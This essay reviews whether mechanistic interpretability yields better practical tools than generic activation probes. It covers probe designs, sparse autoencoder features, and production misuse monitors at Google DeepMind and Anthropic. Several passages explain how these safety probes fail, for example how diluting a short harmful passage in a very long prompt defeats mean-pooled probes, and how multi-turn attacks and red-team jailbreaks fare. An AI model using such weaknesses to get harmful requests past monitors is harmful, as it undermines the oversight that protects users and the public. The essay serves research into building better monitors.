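# Does Mechanistic Interpretability Produce Better Practical Tools than Generic Probing?

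## What is being compared?

Mechanistic interpretability studies which components and representations inside a neural network produce its behaviour, and how. Most of the work concerns language models, which researchers want not only to understand but also to monitor, correct and predict. Engineers already have a much simpler tool for one practical job, reading a fact about an input from the network's internal state. This tool, called a probe, is a small classifier or regressor trained on the internal vectors of a frozen network, using labelled examples. Training a probe requires no theory of how the network works.

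*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that interpretability tools should be compared fairly with relevant baselines on real tasks that haven't been cherry-picked. For detection and prediction, the relevant baseline is usually a probe. The evidence comes from language models and from models of biological data, including scGPT, a transformer for single-cell gene measurements. A 2026 preprint reports a clear win over probes on scGPT.

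### From a message to a vector

Suppose a hotel chain wants to pick out complaints among its guests' messages, and one message reads "The room was not clean". A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, first cuts the text into tokens (here, roughly the five words) and replaces each token with a vector of numbers from a learned table. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ does this:

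h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h′(ℓ) is the stream just after the attention update, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the activation at any depth is therefore the initial token vector plus everything earlier components have added, so analysts can study one contribution at a time.

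Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At the start, the vector at "clean" represents only that word and perhaps its position in the sentence. A head compares this vector with the vectors at the positions it can draw on, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the vector at "clean". If a head puts most of its weight on "not", the activation at "clean" can then encode that the room was dirty. Each layer runs many heads in parallel.

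The last layer still outputs five vectors, one per token. Averaging them gives one vector for the whole message, called its embedding. In scGPT, the positions stand for genes instead of words, and the embedding summarises a cell.

### The generic probe

For a yes-or-no label, the usual linear probe is a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of activations:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

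The vector h is an activation or an embedding, w holds one weight for each entry in h, b is an offset, and p is the estimated probability that the message is a complaint. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the error on labelled messages while the language model stays fixed. If h has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 parameters. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

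A probe is generic if the engineer builds it without identifying which heads or other components detected that the guest was unhappy. The engineer chooses a layer, collects labels, runs the messages through the model and fits w and b. If the input is the embedding, the result is an embedding probe. The probe is still generic if the engineer tries several layers and keeps the best one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this sweep as a standard way to find where a label is easiest to recover, though it shows only how readable the label is at each layer.

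### What an analysis can locate

A mechanism-based tool starts from something that researchers have found inside the network. One candidate is a set of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single coordinates of an activation tend to respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks pack more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions. An SAE is a second, much smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features out of a large set:

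encoder: z = ReLU(E h + a)

decoder: ĥ = D z + c

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D gives that feature's direction in the activation space. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most entries of z to zero by penalising their size, and λ sets the balance between them. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but a count gives gradient descent almost no slope to follow. Barez and colleagues explain that the SAE could lower the size penalty without making z any sparser, by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. Trainers typically prevent this by fixing each column's length at one.

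Zhang and colleagues give typical feature set sizes of 16 to 128 times the model's width, or 65,536 to 524,288 features for a 4,096-number activation. Barez and colleagues give a lower range of 2 to 16 times, depending on the layer. The features are learned without labels, which are needed only to fit an SAE probe that takes z as input instead of h. In the hotel case, one might hope for a feature that is active on negated praise and a probe that needs little else.

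Such a feature may not exist. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. The reconstruction also loses information, and a tool that receives only z has no access to what the SAE dropped. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

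A different kind of analysis looks for the components that affect the model's output. Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see how the output changes. If F is some output of interest, such as the model's score for the answer "complaint", the effect of an attention head is F with the head switched off minus F in the normal run. Researchers can also patch the head, replacing its output with the one it produces on a contrasting message such as "The room was very clean". Both tests need a separate run for each component. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so testing them all takes 1,024 runs per message. Gradient-based attribution can approximate the effect of zeroing each head with only one forward and one backward pass. Approximating the effect of patching takes one more forward pass, on the contrasting message. Both approximations treat the network as locally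 linear, which it is not, so Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the top-ranked components with real interventions. A practical tool might then be a small classifier fitted to the outputs of the few heads that pass this check.

The third source is geometric structure in the weights themselves. Before scaling, the score that a head computes for a pair of positions i and j is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, with M = W_Q W_Kᵀ

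where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations at the two positions and W_Q and W_K are weight matrices that training has fixed. M determines which directions in one vector match which directions in another, so it amounts to a learned rule of comparison. A second product of weight matrices determines what information the head moves once the match is made. Anyone with the weights can study both without running a single message, and can lift M out of the network and apply it to other vectors. The algorithm extracted from scGPT belongs to this family.

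### Information that is present and information that is used

High probe accuracy shows that a label can be decoded from an activation, but not that the network uses that information. Activations can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned a correlate of the label. For example, if most of the complaints in the training set came from one hotel, w may largely track that hotel's name.

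One check on use is amnesic probing, a form of ablation that deletes the probe's direction from the activation,

h̃ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

and then measures whether the model's behaviour changes. A large change is evidence that the model was using the information. No change is weaker evidence of the opposite, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran tests of this kind where the right answer is known. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model must track which opener is still unmatched. Probes could also decode the nesting depth and the distance between brackets. On harder versions of the task, the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth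 at 0.67, yet deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the head's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-range pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen connection.

The same experiment gives the best reason to expect mechanism-based tools to keep working under distribution shift, when the data a tool is used on differs from the data it was trained on. When the test strings were outside the training range in length or depth, attention to the correct opener stayed near-perfect, and so did the model's own accuracy. The depth and distance probes still ranked cases in roughly the right order, but their numerical predictions became worse than always guessing the average. The hope is that this generalises, because a mechanism that a network relies on has had to work across all of its training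 data, whereas a probe has only had to work on a modest labelled set, where a shortcut scores as well as the intended feature.

This hope has some weaknesses. The models are toys, and their tasks depend on finding a single matching token. A further test by Sharma and colleagues also indicated that the depth and distance directions help compute the attention pattern, so "unused" would be too strong a word for them. They also trained a model on template sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject across intervening nouns. A probe for the subject's grammatical number, which the task requires, kept an accuracy of at least 0.99 under shift, while the accuracy of a probe for the number of intervening nouns collapsed. So an ordinary probe can be robust if its label happens to match something the task requires. A network's mechanism may also be a brittle shortcut, in which case a tool built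 on it would be brittle too.

Not every job requires information that the model uses. Barez and colleagues insist on the difference between information that can be decoded and information that is used, but they grant that a safety filter only has to detect a warning sign, so the sign only has to be present.

The difference also explains a disagreement over terms. Barez and colleagues hold that probing alone does not count as mechanistic interpretability, because it supports no causal claim. Sharkey and colleagues include probes in the field as a way to find where a network represents a chosen human concept. Zhang and colleagues list probing among the field's localization methods but rate its causal strength as weak. For comparing tools, the useful distinction is how each tool was built. A classifier fitted to a whole layer is generic, but the same classifier is mechanism-based if it is fitted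 to ten heads identified by ablation. SAE probes also count as mechanism-based, with the reservation that an SAE decomposes activations into features, and its training does not establish that the network uses them.

### Three senses of "better"

A tool can be more accurate than a probe, be more portable, or require fewer resources, and being better in one of these ways implies little about the others.

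Methods differ in how many training labels, how much computing time and how many fitted parameters they need, and a method that needs less of one can need more of another. Training an SAE takes no labels but a lot of computing, and developers typically have to repeat it for each layer. A search by ablation may take thousands of runs but produce a classifier smaller than any whole-layer probe. Whether such a tool counts as efficient depends on whether the resources used to find it are included. It seems fair to exclude them when many users share one published analysis, but not when each new label needs its own analysis.

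Measuring accuracy requires a measure and a test set. The usual measure for classifiers is AUROC, the chance that the tool scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a tool for detecting complaints gives three complaints scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two ordinary messages scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a complaint with an ordinary message, and the complaint scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A hotel manager using the tool would still have to choose the score above which a message deserves a reply.

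The choice of test set matters as much. A probe trained on messages from beach hotels may do very well on new messages from beach hotels but badly on messages from ski lodges. If mechanism-based tools have an advantage, it should appear mainly on unfamiliar data like the ski lodge messages, according to the argument from used information, so a tie on familiar data would not rule it out.

Portability includes that same move to new data without retraining, but it can also mean carrying a tool over to a new model. A generic probe cannot do this as it stands, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Rotating every vector, and the weights that act on them, would leave the network's computation intact but make the old w useless. Two models that encode complaints equally well can therefore need quite different probes. The most ambitious kind of portable tool would not need the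 host model at all. Using a probe on a language model's activations requires running the language model on every new message, whereas an algorithm copied out of the weights could, in principle, run by itself.

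## How good and how cheap is an ordinary probe?

A linear probe needs the host model's activations, but a company that has deployed the model already computes them to answer each prompt. The probe adds only one weighted sum of those numbers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count the operations for a probe that uses activations from every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. One multiplication and one addition per activation come to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on a language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

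A hotel chain sorting a million stored messages would lose this saving, because it would have to run the host model just for the probe. A customer who gets only text back from a provider has no activations to probe.

### From many activations to one score

The harder question is how accurate such a cheap tool can be. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took activations from one layer, halfway through the model. A prompt of n tokens has n activations at that layer, x₁ to xₙ, and a monitor needs one score for the whole prompt, so every probe design includes a rule for combining them. The simplest is the mean-pooled linear probe:

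f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Averaging the activations and then applying w gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Either way, the probe can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose that each token of the passage scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above 0. If 20 tokens out of 100 are harmful, the mean is 0.2 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 1,000, the mean is −0.88 and the probe doesn't flag it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the length of a large codebase, the mean is −0.9999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

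An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), dealt with this by using a moving average. They trained the probe on averaged activations as before. In use, they gave each token its own score sⱼ, updated a running average a, and kept the highest value it reached:

aⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) aⱼ₋₁, with a₀ = 0 and α = 0.5

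f = maxⱼ aⱼ

Prompt length no longer dilutes the signal. In the example, the first harmful token raises the running average from −1 to 2, and the second raises it to 3.5. But a single stray token with a score of 5 would also raise it to 2 and set off a false alarm.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small two-layer network first turns each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ, and then

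f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) (vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

For each h, the vector vₕ scores the tokens and the vector qₕ sets their weights. Each pair is called a head because it works much like an attention head in a transformer, but it is part of the probe and is trained on the labels. The server can keep the numerator and denominator as running sums, so the computation grows only linearly with prompt length.

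Suppose a probe with one head has q·y = 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the 1,000-token prompt, the score rises from −0.88 to 3.5, well above the threshold. In the 900,000-token prompt, the score is −0.98 because the ordinary tokens are numerous enough to outweigh the harmful ones.

The MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

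f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

With one head, the example now scores 5 at any length. But taking the maximum gives long prompts more chances for a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scored 5, about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts would contain one, compared with about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

The rolling-window attention probe is a compromise that computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. If all tokens had equal weight, a window with one stray token and nine ordinary ones would average −0.4, while a window inside the harmful passage would still average 5. But a stray token with a very high attention weight can still dominate its window.

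### How the Gemini probes performed

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested them on data that differed from the training set. The test sets included coding prompts from a Google product that had supplied no training data, innocent security questions that resemble attacks, and conversations that turn malicious only after several turns. The team made long prompts by placing short requests before, after or between whole software repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

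For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. The overall error is a weighted average of the error rates on all test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The main results of Kramár and colleagues were:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
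|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
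| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The results on long prompts largely matched the arithmetic. Averaging missed almost every attack, while taking a plain maximum caught almost all of them but raised too many false alarms. The rolling window kept both missed attacks and false alarms low without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

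The last three rows are for language models asked whether the prompt is an attack. In one caption, the team claims that its probes outperform language models, but in the results table Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than any probe. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so it is fairer to call the best probes comparable to Flash and Pro. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The weighting also hides some large gaps. For example, the rolling-window probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. Attackers who adapt to the monitor remain an unsolved problem for both probes and language models.

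A company can also combine a probe with a language model in a cascade, where the probe classifies prompts with clearly low or clearly high scores and the language model classifies the rest. A cascade of the best probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade's error is lowest when it sends somewhat more prompts to Flash (the paper gives 8% in one place and about 3% in another). Sending still more raises the error again, presumably because Flash then misclassifies some prompts that the probe had right. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into production.

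### Activation-reusing classifiers at Anthropic

In Anthropic's 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separately trained classifiers of different sizes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The moving-average probe did about as well as a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the guarded model. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, which uses 0.6%. They also retrained only the model's last layer for the task, reusing the computation from the layers below it. This did as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the model. As the first stage of a cascade, either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

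The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The attacks in the test data targeted other classifiers, so the study doesn't show how well the probes would perform against attacks designed for them.

The moving average did well here but badly on Gemini. One likely reason is that Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation data without long prompts. A maximum over 900,000 tokens has far more chances to cross such a threshold than a maximum over a few hundred.

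The 2026 system also monitors the model's reply while the model is writing it. This creates a problem in training, because each label covers a whole exchange, and an exchange that ends badly may begin harmlessly. If training penalised every token equally, it would push the probe towards calling the harmless opening dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens to get z̄ₜ, so that one odd token would matter less, and they weighted the training loss towards the positions with the highest scores:

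L = Σₜ ωₜ · CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for yes-or-no labels. If the smoothed scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 4, the third gets 99.7% of the weight, so rating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting produces a large loss for a confident false alarm.

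They tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack earlier systems, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a classifier fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and beating a classifier a third that size. Leaving out either training change or using fewer layers made the probe worse. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

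Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave better results than using either alone or combining two language-model classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with Haiku's. In the production system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier and about an eighth as much as a cascade without a probe. According to Anthropic's public announcement, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

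It is less clear that the probe made the system harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, and five in 569,000 on the cascade without one. The rate is lower with the probe, but the counts are too small to show a real difference between the systems.

### Polynomial probes

A linear probe adds up separate contributions from the entries of an activation, so it cannot respond to a combination of them. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe on the mean activation z and add terms of higher degree:

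P(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

The squared terms depend on pairs of entries, the cubed terms on triples, and so on. Training fits the linear part first and then adds one degree at a time, so the sum up to any degree is a usable classifier. This lets a single probe work as a cascade, skipping the higher terms if the linear part already gives a probability close to 0 or 1. At suitable settings, the cascade performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

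The full polynomial probe was only slightly better than the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues tested both on four models with up to 30 billion parameters, using WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They measured F1, a score that is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. The full polynomial improved F1 by between 0.04 and 1.35 points out of 100. Scores for both kinds of probe differed far more between datasets, and were roughly 10 to 13 points lower on the official test set than on validation data, a random share of the training set.

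### Output confidence

On at least one task, detecting wrong answers to trivia questions, output confidence did better than a probe. Output confidence is the probability a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, adjusted for length. The model produces it anyway, and it needs no labels or training. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on seven open models, using 500 questions.

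Confidence beat the probe in all five models with 410 million parameters or more, by 0.023 to 0.101 AUROC. The largest gap was for Pythia-6.9B, where confidence scored 0.761 and the probe 0.660. (The paper's text gives this gap as 0.157, which doesn't match its table.) The probe was slightly ahead in the two smaller models, where neither method worked well. The comparison favored the probe in one respect, because its figure is the best of five token positions. But 500 questions are few for training a probe on activations with up to 4,096 entries, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models and training sets.

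A probe can give a warning before the model has written anything, when there is no output confidence to measure. In this study the early warnings were weak, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.66. Output confidence also doesn't help detect misuse, because a model can answer a dangerous question with high confidence.

Roy and colleagues also tried to use the probe to correct mistakes by shifting the activations along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. This corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the models, which fits the earlier point that a network need not use everything a probe can decode. The test was crude, though, because it changed the activation at only one token position, and no such shift can supply a fact that the model never learned.

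### Engineering or knowledge of mechanisms?

Almost none of these improvements came from knowing how the host model detects a dangerous request. None of the probes used SAE features, or attention heads that an analysis had singled out. Kramár and colleagues used the middle layer, and Anthropic's 2026 system uses every layer. The fix for long prompts follows from the arithmetic of averages and would apply to long sequences of vectors from any source. Cascades work because a classifier that needs little compute can decide the easy cases and because different classifiers make different mistakes.

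An automated search for better probes supports this reading. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the highest-scoring versions. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived on its own at one close to MultiMax. Its final design had an overall error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the rolling-window probe's. The search had some long prompts in its validation data, which the hand-designed probes did not, but it used no analysis of Gemini's components.

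One design did use general knowledge of transformers. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues also tried appending a question about whether the prompt was harmful and probing only the last token, so that the model's attention heads would gather the relevant information there. This did about as well as the moving-average probe but took more compute, because the model had to process the extra text.

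Polynomial probes offer some insight after the fact, because the formula shows exactly how much each pair of entries contributed to a score. For one prompt about building a nuclear bomb, the total score was 18.11, and the most influential pairs contributed about 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs have no obvious meaning to a human.

A mechanism-based tool can therefore save very little computation where the host model is already running. Whether it is more accurate than a probe may depend on how carefully its developers trained the probe. In a side experiment on public datasets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained had a median AUROC of 0.814. Logistic regression, also a linear classifier, had reached 0.944 in earlier work on the same data. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had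 tuned for much larger probes. A new tool with an AUROC of 0.9 would have outperformed only the weaker of these two baselines.

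## Do sparse autoencoder features make better probes?

Researchers hope that a few SAE features will match concepts the model uses, leaving a probe much less to learn. To detect complaints, for example, an SAE probe might only need positive weights on a feature for negated praise and another for refund requests. It should therefore need fewer labels than a raw-activation probe. It should also have fewer chances to learn a shortcut, and so perform better under distribution shift.

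There is also reason to expect an SAE probe to do worse than a raw probe, because the SAE loses some of the information in the activation. The raw probe should do better when there are plenty of clean labels. The SAE probe has its best chance when labels are few or unreliable, or when the data change after training.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this hypothesis in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, some easy, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The main experiments used Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on it. The team took the activation at the last token of each text from layer 20, the layer where raw-activation probes performed best.

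The SAEs had between about 16,000 and 1 million features, so the team first selected a few for each task. For each feature i, they compared its average strength in the positive training examples (the set T₁) with its average strength in the negative ones (T₀):

dᵢ = | (1/|T₁|) Σ zⱼᵢ (over j in T₁) − (1/|T₀|) Σ zⱼᵢ (over j in T₀) |

Here zⱼᵢ is the strength of feature i in example j. The probe then used only the k features with the largest dᵢ, with k = 16 or k = 128. In the hotel example, a feature for negated praise that averages 3.0 on complaints and 0.2 on other messages has d = 2.8 and would probably be selected.

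The formula can rank features badly because they are not all on the same scale. A feature for beaches that averages 5.0 on complaints and 4.5 on other messages has d = 0.5, so it would rank above a feature that is always 0.4 on complaints and 0 on everything else, even though the second feature separates the two perfectly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) points out this problem and reports that Kantamneni's team got better results with a normalised formula when k was below 32. For larger k, normalising made little difference, presumably because the good features are selected anyway.

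Each SAE probe was a logistic regression. The team compared these probes with five methods that used the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of similar examples), XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each.

With so many probes, a researcher can easily mistake chance for an improvement. Suppose every probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 on some task, and test scores vary independently around this value with a standard deviation of 0.02. A researcher who trains six SAE probes and reports the best test score will get about 0.825 on average. The apparent gain over a single raw probe that scores 0.80 is due entirely to chance.

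Kantamneni and colleagues prevented this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods that an engineer has available. For each task, the engineer picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and then scores only this method on separate test data. If P is the set of baselines and S the set of SAE probes, then

gain = test AUROC of the method picked from P and S together − test AUROC of the method picked from P alone

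A probe that scores best on the validation data by luck has no such advantage on the test data. Adding useless probes therefore gives an average gain of zero, or a loss if the lucky probe is worse than the one it replaced. The gain also measures how much an engineer would benefit from having SAE probes available.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The gain on the other 99 was zero because the engineer would have picked the same probe with or without SAEs. The average gain across all tasks was slightly negative, so on the 14 tasks the SAE probes must have done a little worse on the test data, on average, than the baselines they replaced. On Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes did well on a few tasks but did not significantly improve results overall.

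### Few, unbalanced or wrong labels

These first results are weak evidence against the hypothesis, since a raw probe with plenty of balanced data leaves little room for improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as 2 examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any level of difficulty.

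On very small training sets, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the team broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe, which gave it many chances to improve the results. The quiver test doesn't work with mislabelled data because the validation labels are wrong too, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average. The Llama experiments led to the same conclusion for all three kinds of difficulty.

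Tyagi and Heimersheim looked at a more extreme case, in which an engineer has between 1 and 10 positive examples but many negative ones. This could happen if a company had caught its model lying only a few times. They tried 13 probe designs, including SAE probes with 1,024 features. Two changes to the training data helped, and neither requires an SAE. For the five best designs on a spam task, training on 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised AUROC by 0.045 on average. Doubling the positive examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones.

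### New kinds of data

Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression on raw activations generally beat the SAE probe when the data changed, which is when a robust set of concepts should be most useful. They trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered versions, for example by translating the texts into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. This evidence is thinner than the rest because it covers only eight tasks and one SAE, with no replication on Llama.

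*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test at Google DeepMind on a single task, recognising prompts in which the user wants to cause harm. The researchers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples from other sources to test performance under distribution shift. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a text meant to get the model to comply. Others came with an instruction that made them harmless, such as asking only how many words the request contained. The jailbreaks and harmless instructions in the distribution-shift test set differed from those in training.

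The raw linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and shifted data. No single SAE feature matched it, though the best one came close in some cases. Probes on five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on shifted data, the opposite of what the team had expected. The team had also trained the SAEs further on chats, in case the original ones lacked features for this kind of text. This helped, but the SAE probes still did worse than the raw probe.

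*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model can tell which questions are answerable, and its results were less one-sided. Raw probes beat SAE features on the type of data used for training. On four other datasets, the results were mixed and the raw probes' performance varied a lot. So raw probes aren't always robust, but choosing an SAE feature instead doesn't reliably fix that.

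Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the SAE probes' poor transfer. The selected features might be shortcuts, or they might be on topic but too narrow to work on the changed data. To test this, the team took the top eight features for each of three tasks with poor transfer. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and another model, o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance. The team then removed features from the bottom of the ranking. If shortcuts caused the poor transfer, the smaller probes should transfer better.

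Pruning to the top feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment, but each gain made up for only a small part of the drop caused by the shift. Pruning failed for recognising politicians, according to the appendix, so the increase of 0.077 reported in the main text is probably a decrease.

The feature for living rooms supports the second explanation. It separated English texts with the phrase from those without it almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French texts. The feature that o1 ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, did slightly better on the French texts, at 0.65. When the team gave the model the phrase in 15 other languages, the living room feature responded more weakly to all of them than to English, and not at all to French. Its description was "mentions of living rooms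 or parlors", so a feature can evidently have a sensible description and still track particular words.

### Apparent advantages and stronger baselines

SAE features did have some advantages at first, including in finding shortcuts in the data. When the task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing, a single feature had an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It also responded most to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same discovery.

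The DeepMind team similarly found that one of their best features for detecting harmful intent was a question mark detector, which worked because only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes. The raw probe therefore benefited from a discovery made with SAEs, and would probably have transferred less well without it. The team thought they might have found the problem another way, given more time.

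SAE features also helped find wrong labels. In CoLA, a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled "grammatical". The majority vote of three language models differed from the original labels for 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression trained on the original labels also picked out mislabelled sentences, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco."

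On this dataset the SAE kept a partial advantage. Measured against the language models' votes, the single feature, a 128-feature SAE probe and logistic regression had about the same accuracy. But on the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst, so the feature must have made more mistakes on the other sentences. It may have done best on the mislabelled sentences simply because it had less capacity to learn the errors in the training labels.

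The third advantage concerned information spread over many tokens. In *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (2024), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations on a dataset about biological weapons. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text and, to keep the comparison fair, did the same with each coordinate of the raw activation. This is a poor baseline because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so the maximum of any one of them has no particular meaning.

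Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same thing on a sample of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of the tasks. With maximum values from the whole text, they won on 19.6%. The team then added an attention probe for raw activations and let validation data decide between whole-text and last-token versions on both sides. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. (The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper describes a sample of 60, so a few tasks make a large difference.)

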